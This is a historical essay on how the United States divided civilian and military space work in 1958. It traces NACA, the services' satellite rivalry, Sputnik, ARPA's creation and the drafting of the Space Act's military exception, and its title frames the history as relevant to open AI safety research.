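# How the United States Divided Civilian and Military Space Work in 1958, and What It Suggests for AI Safety Research

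## Who ran American space work before 1958?

In 1958 the United States divided its space work between civilian and military agencies. The Department of Defense kept the military projects. A new civilian agency, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), took science and exploration, and the law that created it required it to publish what it learned. AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended and to measure the dangers they pose. The 1958 division bears on whether that research can stay open while defense agencies work on the same technology in secret.

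Before 1958, the Army, Navy and Air Force owned the rockets and ran the satellite projects. The government also had a large system of civilian laboratories for flight research, but the laboratories' leaders had mostly kept them out of space work.

### NACA

That system belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, or NACA. Congress created it in 1915 through a rider to a Navy spending bill, when the United States reportedly had 23 airplanes and France had 1,400. It started as an unpaid committee of twelve that met twice a year. Manufacturers and universities showed little interest in the research it wanted done, so it built its own laboratory at Langley, Virginia, which opened in 1920. According to NASA's *The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics*, the committee later added the Ames laboratory in California and an engine laboratory in Cleveland, and its yearly budget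 had reached $78 million by 1957. NASA took over the three laboratories and about 8,000 NACA employees, by the Defense Media Network's count.

NACA's engineers tested models in wind tunnels, ran engines in test chambers and wrote up the results. They did not design aircraft for production or fly them in service. Officially, NACA did "fundamental research" while the services and the manufacturers did development. NASA (2015), in a history of its aeronautics work, treats this description as a political compromise that protected the military's own research and kept the government from competing with private firms, and says the actual studies ranged from pure theory to very practical troubleshooting. Much of the practical work was for the military. During the Second World War, Langley received an early production copy of each new military aircraft for testing. After the war, NACA worked with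 the Air Force and Bell Aircraft on the X-1, which in October 1947 became the first airplane to pass the speed of sound. NACA also flew a series of experimental planes with the Air Force through the 1950s.

NACA was civilian, but much of its work was classified. Research is classified when the government withholds it on national security grounds from anyone without a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is an official decision that a person may see secrets up to a certain level. "Need to know" is a separate and, in practice, stricter test, because the person's own job must require the particular secret. An engineer with a high clearance may still have no right to read another project's files. Researchers cannot publish classified results in journals, and most of the people who could check or build on those results cannot see them unless the government declassifies the work.

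NACA published both openly and in secret. NACA's key to its report series, from the early 1950s, includes wartime "Advance Confidential" reports and others that first went to a limited audience and were later reprinted. Its index for 1953 and 1954 lists older documents that were declassified during the twelve months it covered. Commercial concerns also restrained publication. NACA, Congress, the armed services and manufacturers all worried that even the public reports gave away an American advantage that American firms should have been able to profit from.

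NACA's leaders regarded missiles as weapons, and therefore the military's responsibility, and they thought space lay outside their mandate. Some of their engineers did research on rockets and reentry anyway. The Cleveland laboratory tested small rocket engines and settled on liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen as the best fuel combination. At Ames, Harvey Allen worked out that a blunt nose would protect a vehicle reentering the atmosphere better than the sharp noses then in military designs. But NACA's official reluctance lasted until Sputnik. On October 3, 1957, its secretary, John Victory, reviewed the talks for an open house in Cleveland and ordered the speakers to remove their references to space flight. The references were restored after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik the next day.

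### Three services, several satellites

By then the services had spent eleven years competing over satellites, though nobody had built one. In the spring of 1946 the Navy brought a satellite proposal to a joint Army-Navy board. General Curtis LeMay, who ran research for the Army's air arm, ordered a crash study from Project RAND, a new advisory group at Douglas Aircraft, and received a 324-page report before the board met again. The historian Dwayne Day, in *Invitation to Struggle*, interprets this as an attempt to secure the field against the Navy. The Air Force became a separate service in 1947, and within months its leaders declared that it had "logical responsibility for the Satellite." Six years later, the Army either did not know of that claim or ignored it.

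The Air Force wanted a satellite that could photograph the Soviet Union. RAND finished a design study in March 1954, and the Air Force turned it into a program called Weapon System 117L, or WS-117L. The reconnaissance satellite would weigh thousands of pounds and launch on the Atlas, an intercontinental missile then in development. The Air Force planned to have it operating by 1963. In July 1956 Air Force headquarters approved the plan and allocated $3 million, less than a tenth of what full development required. Funding was low partly because bomber pilots dominated the Air Force and preferred to spend on bombers. Donald Quarles, the civilian Secretary of the Air Force, also thought such satellites were still a long way from practical. Even so, the military project came before the scientific one. An official history released in 2025 by the National Reconnaissance Office, today's spy satellite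 agency, dates the whole American space effort to 1954, when the Air Force got permission to begin preliminary work on reconnaissance, and puts the decision for a scientific satellite about a year later.

The Army had the best rocket team. Wernher von Braun and his colleagues had built the V-2 missile for Germany during the war, and the Army had brought them to the United States and eventually settled them at Huntsville, Alabama. In 1954 von Braun proposed launching a small satellite with existing missile parts. The government turned him down in 1955 and 1956, and the White House expressly forbade the Huntsville group to develop satellites. One of von Braun's deputies nonetheless went to see James Van Allen, a physicist at Iowa, about instruments that an Army rocket might carry, and the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California quietly began building a satellite. The Army also tried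 to move into the Air Force's mission. In April 1957 it proposed its own television spy satellite, which was essentially the bid that the electronics firm RCA had lost in the WS-117L competition.

The Navy had the only approved satellite that was near launch. The project grew out of the International Geophysical Year, a multinational program to study the Earth and its surroundings that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The program's organizers called for scientific satellites in 1954, and in the summer of 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to launch one.

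A Pentagon committee then chose among the services' proposals for the American satellite and picked the Naval Research Laboratory's Vanguard, a new rocket that drew on research rockets and was not directly connected to a weapon. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, nominally directed the project, while the Navy built the rocket. Vanguard was the only satellite program with all the money it needed. The first estimate was $15 million to $20 million, and by late 1957 the figure was ten times that. The Defense Department and the Science Foundation each hoped the other would pay, and the CIA contributed $2.5 million.

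### Why the first satellite had to look scientific

A motive that the White House kept secret helps explain the CIA's contribution. President Eisenhower feared a surprise nuclear attack, and the United States knew very little about what the Soviet military had or was doing. Flying cameras over Soviet territory was illegal because a country controls its airspace. The Air Force did it anyway in early 1956, when it released 516 camera balloons to drift across the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government protested. A satellite would inevitably cross every country beneath its orbit, but no law defined where airspace ended and space began.

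In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested settling the question in America's favor by first launching a small scientific satellite. If other governments let it pass overhead, they would find it hard to object later to a larger one with a camera. The panel called the principle "freedom of space." Eisenhower approved a policy on these lines in May 1955. The policy's text, preserved with the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), describes the scientific satellite as a test of the principle and warns against any international arrangement that would imply a need for other countries' consent. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting*, Quarles later told the council more bluntly that the reconnaissance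 satellites were meant to see behind the Iron Curtain, and that operating them would require establishing the doctrine of freedom of outer space.

The White House announced the satellite on July 29, 1955. *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955) presented it to the public as a scientific project, the American contribution to the Geophysical Year. Under the policy, the satellite and much of the information about its orbit would be public, but "the means of launching would be classified." Other scientists could therefore track the satellite and use its data without learning how the rocket worked.

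It is now well documented that this motive lay behind the decision to have a scientific satellite at all. The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* reports that the idea came from Richard Bissell, a CIA official, and that the government did not release the intelligence section of the Killian panel's report until the late 1990s. The motive's role in the choice of Vanguard over von Braun's rocket is less clear. Day's earlier account gives the Army rocket's obvious military ties as one reason for its rejection. Michael Neufeld later found, according to The Space Review's summary, that the committee was comparing rockets, satellites and tracking systems, that the Navy did well on the last two, and that one vote, which nobody has been able to explain, decided the choice.

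The motive certainly held the military program back. R. Cargill Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* reports that in November 1956 Quarles ordered the Air Force to stop all work toward building a WS-117L vehicle and forbade even a mockup without his personal permission. No military satellite was to reach orbit before a scientific one. When Bernard Schriever, the Air Force general in charge of the program, mentioned space in a speech the following February, the Pentagon told him not to use the word again. In July 1957 new spending limits effectively reduced WS-117L to a study.

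### September 1957

By the end of September 1957, there was a loose arrangement in which the military would launch and support every American satellite, whatever its purpose, and civilian scientists, at universities or under the National Academy of Sciences, would design and build the scientific payloads. This division of work went back to the years just after World War II, when an Army colonel with parts for more than 100 captured V-2s invited scientists to put instruments on the rockets. Although payloads were classed as civilian or military, there were no separate civilian and military space programs, and Day describes the civilian interest as clearly secondary.

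When Congress created NASA in 1958, the military services already held nearly everything a space agency needed apart from NACA's laboratories, including rockets, launch sites, and engineers with launch experience. The services wanted to keep what they had, so a civilian space program of any size would have to take work away from them.

In September 1957 there was no sign that anyone would try to divide civilian and military space work. Eisenhower was careful with money and did not consider space a major enterprise. Four launches over the next four months changed that.

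### From Sputnik to Explorer

The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit on October 4, 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and carried no scientific instruments. American intelligence had expected such a launch, and in July the CIA's director had told Quarles that the Soviets could probably manage one that year. But the public alarm surprised the administration. People were alarmed because a rocket that could launch a satellite could presumably also carry a bomb a long way. Eisenhower tried to play the event down, and on October 10 he told the National Security Council that the existing satellite program was well reasoned and should continue. The services disagreed. The same day, the Air Force combined its plans for piloted spacecraft into a single project, and later that month the Army proposed its spy satellite again. Somebody leaked information about WS-117L to the trade magazine *Aviation Week*.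 Eisenhower had long distrusted the services' desire to expand their territory, and he thought they were now acting on it.

Sputnik 2 followed on November 3, carrying a dog named Laika. At about 1,120 pounds, it left little doubt that Soviet rockets could lift far more than any rocket the Americans had ready. Within days Eisenhower had made Killian his science adviser, which gave civilian scientists a voice in the White House, and on November 8 the Defense Department gave von Braun's team permission to prepare a satellite as a backup to Vanguard. On November 25 Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on missiles and space. By Day's account, Johnson wanted to embarrass the president. But according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, hearing 73 expert witnesses over six weeks moved Johnson from seeing space as a battlefield to seeing scientific and commercial uses in it.

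Vanguard failed on December 6. The Navy's engineers regarded the launch as a test, but the White House had pushed for national television coverage. The rocket rose about four feet, lost thrust, fell back onto the pad and exploded. The *Daily Herald*'s headline the next day, reproduced by Nebraska Studies, was "Oh, What a Flopnik!" The failure looked worse because the Soviets had launched in secret and announced only their successes. It also discredited Vanguard's loose arrangement, in which several sponsors quarreled over costs, and helped the case for putting civilian space work under one agency.

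The Army launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on January 31, 1958, after 84 days of preparation. It weighed 30 pounds, including 18 pounds of instruments, and Van Allen's group in Iowa supplied the main experiment. The launch eased the humiliation, but it also upset the order among the services. The White House had forbidden the Army group to build satellites, and now that group had the only American one in orbit. Its rocket was descended from the kind of missile that the 1955 policy had tried to keep out of sight. The Army now had a strong new claim to a leading part in space, while the Air Force still expected to run the whole program. About a week later, Eisenhower gave all military space projects to a new Pentagon office, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), rather than to either service.

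## Why did Eisenhower create a defense space agency and then a civilian one?

Eisenhower created ARPA to take space projects away from the rival services. When he approved it in February 1958, he seems to have expected the Defense Department to run the whole American space program, including scientific work. Over the next month, his science adviser and budget officials persuaded him that research and exploration needed a civilian agency, and on March 5 he agreed to build one out of NACA.

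### An agency above the services

A week after Sputnik, Eisenhower wondered aloud whether the country needed a fourth military service to handle missiles. His scientific advisers apparently suggested a central agency a few days later, according to Day's essay in NASA's documentary history *Exploring the Unknown* (Logsdon, Day and Launius, eds., 1996, vol. 2). In November, Neil McElroy, the new Secretary of Defense, turned the idea into a proposal for a "Defense Special Projects Agency" that would take over Vanguard, the WS-117L reconnaissance satellite and advanced missile work. It would have its own budget and assign the projects to the services, civilian agencies, universities and companies. McElroy told Congress that an agency placed above the services could concentrate on new technology without being drawn into their immediate needs or rivalries. He still assumed that the Pentagon would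 run all space work.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, objected in a letter on December 6, the day Vanguard exploded. They wanted the services to keep direct authority over their own space projects. General Schriever of the Air Force could accept a new office that set policy, but he thought one that managed projects would duplicate his organization. On December 10 the Air Force went ahead and set up a Directorate of Astronautics. Donald Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, and other civilian officials objected, and the Air Force revoked the order creating it three days later.

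Day thinks episodes like this confirmed Eisenhower's distrust of the services. Eisenhower also had the missile program in mind. In early February he told his staff that he deeply regretted giving it to the services instead of the Secretary of Defense's office, and that feelings now ran so high that changing this would be extremely difficult. Most space projects, by contrast, were still on paper.

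On January 7, 1958, Eisenhower asked Congress for money for the agency, now renamed ARPA. The same day, McElroy asked the services to list the space projects they wanted. The Army's list included rockets that would deliver supplies to paratroopers in enemy territory, and the Air Force's grew to include nuclear rockets to service bases on the moon. Air Force officers took the request as a sign that they would soon be given the lead. But on February 7 Eisenhower met Killian and Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid and an adviser on intelligence, and decided to put ARPA in charge of military space projects, including WS-117L, the weather satellites and the military's plans to put a man in orbit in a capsule. The Air Force kept Dyna-Soar, a proposed space plane, and the CIA got control of a satellite that would send its film back to Earth.

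ARPA's legal authority came from a military construction act that Congress had just passed. The act gave the Secretary of Defense, or an office he chose, permanent power to carry out missile and space projects directly tied to weapons or military requirements. It also let him carry out any other space project the President assigned, including scientific launches, but only for one year. William Finan, a senior official at the Bureau of the Budget, which oversaw agencies' spending and organization for the White House, told the Senate in May that the country had no other authority for a civilian space program. His son quotes the testimony in Finan (2023), *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA*, a history of the Bureau's role.

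ARPA's first director was Roy Johnson, an executive from General Electric. In March he told the civilian secretaries of the services that he would bypass the uniformed chiefs and deal directly with the commands that did the work. The services still had the engineers and the launch sites, but Johnson decided which projects began and how much money they got. The services resented this from the start, and within two years most of ARPA's space work had returned to them or moved to NASA.

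### Killian's two options

ARPA solved the problem of rivalry among the services, but many scientists did not want the military in charge of space research at all. At a meeting of Killian's science advisory committee on December 10, Lloyd Berkner, one of the originators of the International Geophysical Year, said the scientists wanted the controlling agency to be outside the Defense Department. *Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson 2005) treats this as the predominant view among scientists who advised the government.

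Killian was more cautious. In a December 30 memorandum, which Kraemer reprints in *Organizing for Exploration*, he assumed that the Pentagon would have a space agency and wrote that Defense could feasibly sponsor all space research, military and civilian. Defense had the rockets, and he thought it unwise for a new agency to build its own test facilities. But he also gave the scientists' two objections, that Defense might confine the program to narrow military goals and that the rest of the world would conclude that the United States did all its space research for military ends.

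Killian saw two ways to meet these objections. Defense could set up a central space laboratory with a very broad charter, modeled on Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, which also did basic science. Or Defense could keep to its military mission while outside bodies did the basic research. NACA could expand its space work, and the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, could fund projects at universities and in industry.

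Day describes the second option as a new civilian space agency formed around NACA, but Killian proposed something more modest. He wanted to give NACA more money for research, and he worried that too large a program would spoil an organization that worked well because it was small. He leaned toward the second option, writing that such a combination would "probably be the most advantageous," but at the end of 1957 his plan still left the rockets with Defense.

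NACA wanted a larger role because its leaders now saw that aircraft research alone might not keep the organization alive. "We've either got to be in space or run out of business," its director, Hugh Dryden, recalled. In January NACA proposed a national program in which it would work with Defense and the scientific bodies, doing the scientific research and launching the vehicles where it could. Killian cleared the proposal before NACA released it. Erickson points out that Dryden and NACA's chairman, James Doolittle, both sat on Killian's committee, which advised the President on whether to put the civilian program in NACA, the leading candidate, or elsewhere.

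### February 1958

On February 3 Quarles told a White House meeting that Defense should lead in space, with NACA in a subsidiary role, solving particular research problems. The next day Eisenhower discussed the question with Republican congressional leaders, and the notes of that meeting are the best evidence of what he thought at the time. He wanted to avoid duplication. Defense had all the hardware and its needs came first, so he would let it operate the program. For non-military projects, Defense could take orders from "some non-military scientific group." He did not rule out a "great Department of Space" later.

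Vice President Richard Nixon disagreed. He thought a separate agency for peaceful research would look better to the world, and he expected the military to hold back from projects with no apparent military value. Killian also had reservations. When the conversation turned to sending a probe to the moon, Eisenhower said he would rather have a good Redstone, the Army's missile, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon."

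After the meeting Eisenhower asked Killian to work out how to organize the program. Paul Johnston, an aeronautics expert on Killian's staff, consulted lawyers, foundation officials and executives and reported on February 21. He reasoned that exploring space was largely a job for scientists and controlling it largely a job for the military, and that the plans under consideration were mostly for exploration. He conceded that ARPA could start at once, but he expected that an agency inside Defense would find it hard to avoid security restrictions, which might hamper American scientists in international programs.

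This is the clearest statement in the White House papers that secrecy was itself a reason to keep space science out of the Pentagon, but secrecy did not become a main argument. When Killian put his recommendation to Eisenhower two weeks later, he and his co-signers wrote about prestige, foreign relations and the neglect of civilian goals. They said Defense control could make cooperation with other countries harder, but did not mention classification or publication.

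### The four options

At the end of December, Killian had asked the Budget Bureau to plan how to organize the space program. The elder Finan ran the division that did the work, and by early February his staff had four options.

The Bureau decided against putting the civilian program in Defense, even though Defense employed most of the country's rocket and satellite engineers, directly or through contractors, and would have to launch the early satellites in any case. It reasoned that the program's benefits would have little to do with Defense's central mission, and that Defense already had more than enough to do. The planners also thought that civilian and military agencies could cooperate well enough without being in the same department.

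The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, had strong support in Congress. It was civilian, it knew how to manage research contracts, and it was developing a nuclear rocket engine. But the planners expected space vehicles to run on chemical fuels for years to come, and the commission knew almost nothing about designing or testing those vehicles. White House officials had already told its chairman, Lewis Strauss, on February 3 that the commission would not get the job.

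Senator Hubert Humphrey and two colleagues proposed a cabinet-level Department of Science and Technology that would have absorbed the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Science Foundation, the Patent Office and several other bodies. The planners thought Congress would fight over it for too long. They also doubted that science was a sensible basis for a department, since most departments use science for some other purpose.

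The remaining candidate was NACA, which had about 2,000 scientists and engineers and $300 million worth of laboratories. It had worked on rocket engines, heat-resistant materials and the X-15, an experimental aircraft meant to fly beyond the atmosphere. But it knew little about electronics or space medicine and had hardly ever managed a large development contract. It was spending around $100 million a year, and Johnston estimated that the space program would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The Bureau therefore wanted to rebuild NACA as a much more powerful agency.

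It is hard to tell how open the contest was. Enid Bok, an MIT graduate student who interviewed both Killian and the elder Finan for a 1963 study, concluded that the Bureau wrote up the four options partly to strengthen the case for a choice it had already made. The Bureau's reasons against the Atomic Energy Commission and a science department still look sound, so the real choice was between Defense and NACA.

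The planners and the scientists argued about who should run the new agency. NACA's committee chose its own director, and Killian and most of his scientists at first wanted to keep that arrangement. The Bureau insisted on a single head whom the President would appoint and could hold responsible. Killian came to agree because he saw how much money space work might need. NACA's leaders resisted until late March.

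On March 5 Killian took the recommendation to Eisenhower. Percival Brundage, the budget director, and Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired a presidential committee on government organization, had also signed it, although Rockefeller had recently said in public that the military should manage the program. The memorandum proposed putting NACA in charge of the civilian effort and leaving Defense with missiles, missile defense, reconnaissance satellites, military communications and anything else that met a direct military requirement. Eisenhower approved it and told the Bureau to have a bill ready by early April. He also agreed with the Bureau about committees, saying they had "failed badly" to control activities and money.

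### How good were the arguments?

Defense's best argument was that the Soviet Union was ahead and only Defense could act quickly. Killian later recalled that General John Medaris, who commanded the Army's rocket program, and von Braun both called civilian control a terrible mistake that would waste valuable time. The White House conceded in the March 5 memorandum that NACA was "not in a position" to carry out the early launches that American prestige might require, and that the services might have to do them. The need for speed was a reason for Defense to launch satellites in 1958, which ARPA already had the authority to do, but it was not a reason to give Defense permanent control of space science.

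Eisenhower himself worried about duplication, and with good reason. The March 5 memorandum proposed to limit overlap by having Defense use NACA for supporting research, as it did with aircraft. Day judges that NASA duplicated work Defense was already doing, and that the overlap grew when NASA later acquired its own rocket developers.

However, Defense's conduct that spring weakened its case. In May it got NACA to agree that Defense would keep the projects to put a man in space and to build an engine with a million pounds of thrust, though Killian's scientific advisers saw no immediate military use for either. Maurice Stans, the new budget director, complained to Eisenhower that Defense was holding on to anything it felt "might some day have military significance." He warned that dividing scientific projects this way would cause overlap, because there would be no clear line between the two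 agencies' work. Eisenhower had his staff tell both agencies to clear any agreement with the Budget Bureau and Killian's office.

Medaris also told the House that two agencies would need more coordination than one and that this would slow the work. The White House pointed to NACA's decades of friendly cooperation with the services, most of it without formal agreements. I would not put much weight on that record as a guide to how two equals would get along, because NACA had got along with the services largely by helping them with their projects.

 

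When Quarles saw the draft bill at the end of March, he asked for the new agency to have the same relationship with Defense that NACA had always had. The Bureau refused because Eisenhower had approved an independent agency. That independence ended the arrangement that had produced NACA's good relations with the services, which the White House was citing at the time.

The White House's first argument was that military need should not limit research. Nixon had predicted that the services would neglect anything without military value. Their wish lists suggest otherwise, since they were ambitious enough to include bases on the moon. The services were more likely to take on scientific projects and justify them as military ones, which is roughly what Stans complained about in May. Nixon's point applies better to the people who controlled the money. Eisenhower's remark about having no enemies on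 the moon shows why a purely scientific mission might have fared poorly in a defense budget.

The other argument was that the world should see a peaceful program. Defense was, in the words of the March 5 memorandum, a military agency "in law and in the eyes of the world," and other countries would judge the program accordingly. Officials also had a reason they could not give in public. Sputnik had passed over nearly every country without a protest, and Quarles told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a good turn by establishing that space was international. Erickson argues that the administration wanted its program to look as civilian as possible to avoid endangering this precedent, on which the reconnaissance satellites depended.

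Kraemer goes further and writes that the overflight policy "virtually assured" a civilian agency. That is hard to reconcile with the February 4 meeting, where Eisenhower knew the policy well and still preferred the Defense Department. Concern for the satellites probably made a civilian agency more attractive to him, but it was not enough to decide the matter.

### When did Eisenhower decide, and who deserves the credit?

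Historians disagree about when Eisenhower decided on a civilian agency. Finan writes that Killian recommended one by mid-December 1957 and that Eisenhower agreed but kept the decision private. Later in the same article, Finan dates the decision to November. Day and Erickson both write that Eisenhower still favored Defense on February 4, and Erickson credits Killian with changing Eisenhower's mind over the following month.

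The later date has better support. Finan's account of December relies on a speech that his father gave in 1959, while the notes of February 4 record what Eisenhower said at the time. Killian also treated the question as open in his memorandum of December 30, which would be odd if the President had settled it two weeks earlier. Eisenhower may have accepted civilian direction of space science in December without accepting a separate agency, which would fit his suggestion that Defense take orders from a scientific group. Finan dates the approval itself to Killian's meeting with Eisenhower on March 5, while Erickson dates it to the National Security Council meeting the next day. Killian could well have presented the plan at both.

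The people involved also disagreed about whether Congress or the White House had led. An aide advised Lyndon Johnson in October 1957 that Sputnik could unite the Democrats and make him president, and Johnson told Eilene Galloway, a defense analyst at the Library of Congress, that he wanted to make a record in outer space and needed her help. Finan writes that in January Johnson's subcommittee recommended a new civilian agency. But in the wording Erickson quotes, the subcommittee asked for better control of research and development, either within Defense or through "an independent agency." Erickson regards the hearings as partisan but thinks they created an expectation that the administration had to act.

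Congress therefore deserves much of the credit for pushing the government to act, and the White House for the plan. The bills that senators introduced that winter would have used the Atomic Energy Commission or created a science department, but Killian and the Budget Bureau settled on a rebuilt NACA. Johnson's support then mattered a great deal because the Defense Department had powerful allies in Congress. Eisenhower later credited the furor over Sputnik instead, saying it was "really the reason for the creation of NASA."

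Accounts also differ on who wrote the bill. Paul Dembling, NACA's lawyer, said that its terms came from a draft of his. Finan, whose father oversaw the drafting for the Bureau, calls this incorrect, and Dembling's surviving papers support Finan on the main point. Dembling's first draft, of February 25, only amended NACA's 1915 law and did not create an agency. His second, of March 4, created one but had two incompatible ways of appointing the director. The Bureau's team started again on March 18 with a single head under the President. Dembling joined that team and helped write the agency's functions and powers. Gerald Siegel, who worked for Johnson, counted the single head among the Senate's contributions, since the House had wanted something closer to the Atomic Energy Commission.

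Nobody from Defense helped draft the bill. Killian explained that consulting the Pentagon would have led to delay and demands for drastic changes. The Bureau sent the bill to Defense and nine other agencies on March 26 and wanted their comments by noon on March 31. Johnson supposedly said that the bill had "whizzed through the Pentagon on a motorcycle."

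## How did the Space Act separate civilian from military work?

The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, or Space Act, put space work under civilian control, except for military work, which it left to the Defense Department. Congress described military work in general terms rather than listing each side's projects, and left the President to decide doubtful cases. The military exception grew considerably between the first drafts in March and the law Eisenhower signed on July 29, mainly because Congress gave the Defense Department, which had no part in writing the bill, much of what it wanted.

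### The rule and the exception

In section 102(a), Congress made it national policy to use space for "peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind." It did not define "peaceful," but the word cannot have meant "non-military," because the next subsection puts the Defense Department in charge of weapons work in space. A satellite that photographed missile sites could presumably count as peaceful. This reading suited the administration, which wanted other countries to get used to American satellites passing overhead.

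Section 102(b) of the Space Act, reproduced in full in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), gave the government's space activities to "a civilian agency exercising control" over them, except for military work. The Department of Defense would direct activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with" developing weapons systems, military operations or national defense, including "the research and development necessary to make effective provision" for that defense. The President would decide which agency was responsible for an activity.

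"Peculiar to" covers work that only armed forces would do, such as fitting a warhead to a rocket. "Primarily associated with" extends to dual-use work, which involves knowledge or equipment that serves both civilian and military purposes. Defense gets this work if its main connection is military, but Congress didn't say how to judge that. An official could reach different answers by considering who had requested the project, who would use it most, or who would suffer most without it. The test applies to activities rather than equipment, so NASA and Defense could each fly the same rocket.

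The Act's definition of a space activity also left room for dispute. Section 103 covers research into flight, building and operating vehicles "for research purposes," and whatever else exploration may require. A satellite in routine daily service did not obviously qualify. Congress seems to have expected arguments about this, because it told the President to settle disputes over whether a project was an "aeronautical and space activity."

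The Space Act required NASA's Administrator, who heads the agency, and the deputy to come from civilian life. But NASA could still have military people on its staff. It could hire retired officers and, with the President's approval, borrow serving ones.

### How the exception grew

The Budget Bureau's drafting group had a version of the exception by late March. In the fifth draft, which Finan quotes, civilian control was the last of seven objectives, and space activities had to contribute to only "one or more" of them, so civilian control was more a goal than a requirement. The draft exempted research that responded directly to military requirements and work tied mainly to weapons or military operations.

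The bill sent to Congress on April 2 made civilian control a rule and dropped the reference to military requirements. For military work, it provided that the new agency "may act in cooperation with, or on behalf of," the Defense Department, rather than assigning that work to the department. The House and Senate each rewrote this part, and the final law combined their versions.

| Version | Work under the exception | Who does it |
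|---|---|---|
| March draft | Research directly answering military requirements, or tied mainly to weapons or military operations | Not specified |
| April bill | Activities tied mainly to weapons or military operations | The new agency may work with Defense or on its behalf |
| House | The same, plus national defense and the research needed for it | The new agency must cooperate with Defense |
| Senate | Activities tied mainly to weapons development or military operations | Defense |
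| Final law | Activities tied mainly to weapons development, military operations or national defense, including the research needed for it | Defense, with the President determining which agency is responsible |

Defense was slow to object to the April wording. Roy Johnson, ARPA's director, explained to Congress that his colleagues had expected NASA to be an extension of NACA, so they had not worried much about the wording. Even Doolittle, NACA's chairman, testified that he expected no change in relations with the services. Defense officials changed their minds during the House hearings, which ran for 17 days between April 15 and May 12. It became clear there that NASA would launch and operate its own spacecraft, and that people might read the April wording to mean that Defense had to clear its projects with NASA. Van Allen, whose instruments had flown on Explorer 1, told Congress that the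 Department of Agriculture might have more interest in space research than Defense did.

John McCormack, the House majority leader and chair of the House committee, had the opposite worry. He thought the exception was so broad that it would undo the rule. "That covers everything," he objected, since Defense could call almost any satellite military. Defense's witnesses wanted even more freedom and asked Congress not to confine them to projects with "a well-defined requirement." Herbert York, ARPA's chief scientist, said Defense had to be free to do exploratory research that might never lead to military hardware. York also did not see why a civilian agency should have any say over reconnaissance satellites.

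By the end of the hearings, McCormack had changed his mind and wanted to resolve any doubt "on the side of the military." The House added national defense and the bracketed words on research to the exception. It also required the agency to cooperate with Defense, rather than merely allowing it to, but still did not give Defense sole charge of anything.

A Senate committee under Lyndon Johnson heard 20 witnesses over six days in May. Senators from both parties worried that a civilian agency might hold the military back, and the committee's report warned of "great mischief" if the new agency got authority over weapons and military operations. The committee's version of the bill made the Defense Department responsible for such work and told the department to direct it. On July 15, a conference committee took a single day to combine this assignment with the House's language on research. Both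 houses passed the result the next day by voice vote, without debate.

The phrase "primarily associated with" had been there since March, so the important changes were to its scope and consequences. The memorandum Eisenhower approved on March 5 had left Defense with work that met a direct military requirement. By July, Defense could claim research as necessary for national defense before any such requirement existed. The bracketed words gave Defense a legal argument for keeping the kind of projects Budget Director Stans had complained about in May. The word "necessary" sets some limit, but Defense would be the first to judge what was necessary.

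Willis Shapley, who worked on military budgets at the Budget Bureau in 1958, thought these changes mattered less. At a 1992 workshop, transcribed in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), he recalled that the administration had regretted the extra detail but hardly resisted it. He thought the April bill would have let Defense do nearly everything the final law did. He was probably right about Defense's powers, because the act that set up ARPA had already given Defense permanent authority over space projects tied to weapons or military requirements. But the wording also affected which agency had to make its case. The April bill allowed NASA to claim a part in military projects, while the final law put Defense in charge of them, so NASA would have to argue that a project was not really military.

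### Why Defense negotiated in Congress

To avoid delay, Killian had kept the Defense Department out of the drafting group, and many members of Congress objected. Stans replied that the agencies had seen the bill before it went to Congress, and that senior officials in the most affected departments had known its main features well before that.

As Finan notes, excluding Defense meant that the department would have to take any major changes to Congress. This tactic probably protected NASA's independence, since at the end of March Quarles was still trying to give the agency NACA's old supporting role. But it also led Defense to negotiate the exception with legislators, many of whom were more sympathetic than the Bureau was.

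### Why the line stayed loose

The Bureau had not tried to draw a precise line. Stans told Congress that the Bureau had found it almost impossible to write exact divisions into law for agencies with closely related programs. It preferred to let agencies settle disagreements case by case and to bring in the President if they failed. Shapley said that one of the guiding principles of such legislation was to leave "everybody flexibility."

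Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, also opposed a rigid line between civilian and military work. On April 29 he asked the House to define the agency's purposes broadly and make "no attempt to legislate prohibitions on either agency." He wanted to keep Defense free to do space work, whereas the Bureau's concern was the President's freedom to assign it. Loose wording served both aims, so the two sides could agree on it without agreeing on how to divide the work.

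The technology also made civilian and military work hard to separate. General Medaris, who ran the Army's rocket program, told Congress that he found it very difficult to distinguish the scientific, the peaceful and the military even in his own mind. Eilene Galloway, the Library of Congress analyst who advised both committees, wrote in May that a satellite was "practically indivisible" between military and civilian use. She thought the United States needed a civilian agency mainly so that it could negotiate with other nations from a non-military position. If the country had wanted only the most efficient satellite program, she wrote, it could have left everything in ARPA.

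Listing projects by name would have been clearer in 1958, but the country had launched only a handful of small satellites, and nobody knew what the next ones would be for. The House and Senate conferees conceded that there was a "gray area" and that some overlap was unavoidable. They concluded that someone at the highest level of government would have to decide who was responsible for what.

### The President as judge

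Section 201(e) requires the President to survey the space work of all agencies, develop a comprehensive program, assign responsibility for its major activities, and resolve disputes between agencies. The Act was not meant to keep civilian and military work entirely apart, since it also requires him to provide for cooperation between NASA and the Department of Defense and allows him to let both work on the same activity even when one has primary responsibility.

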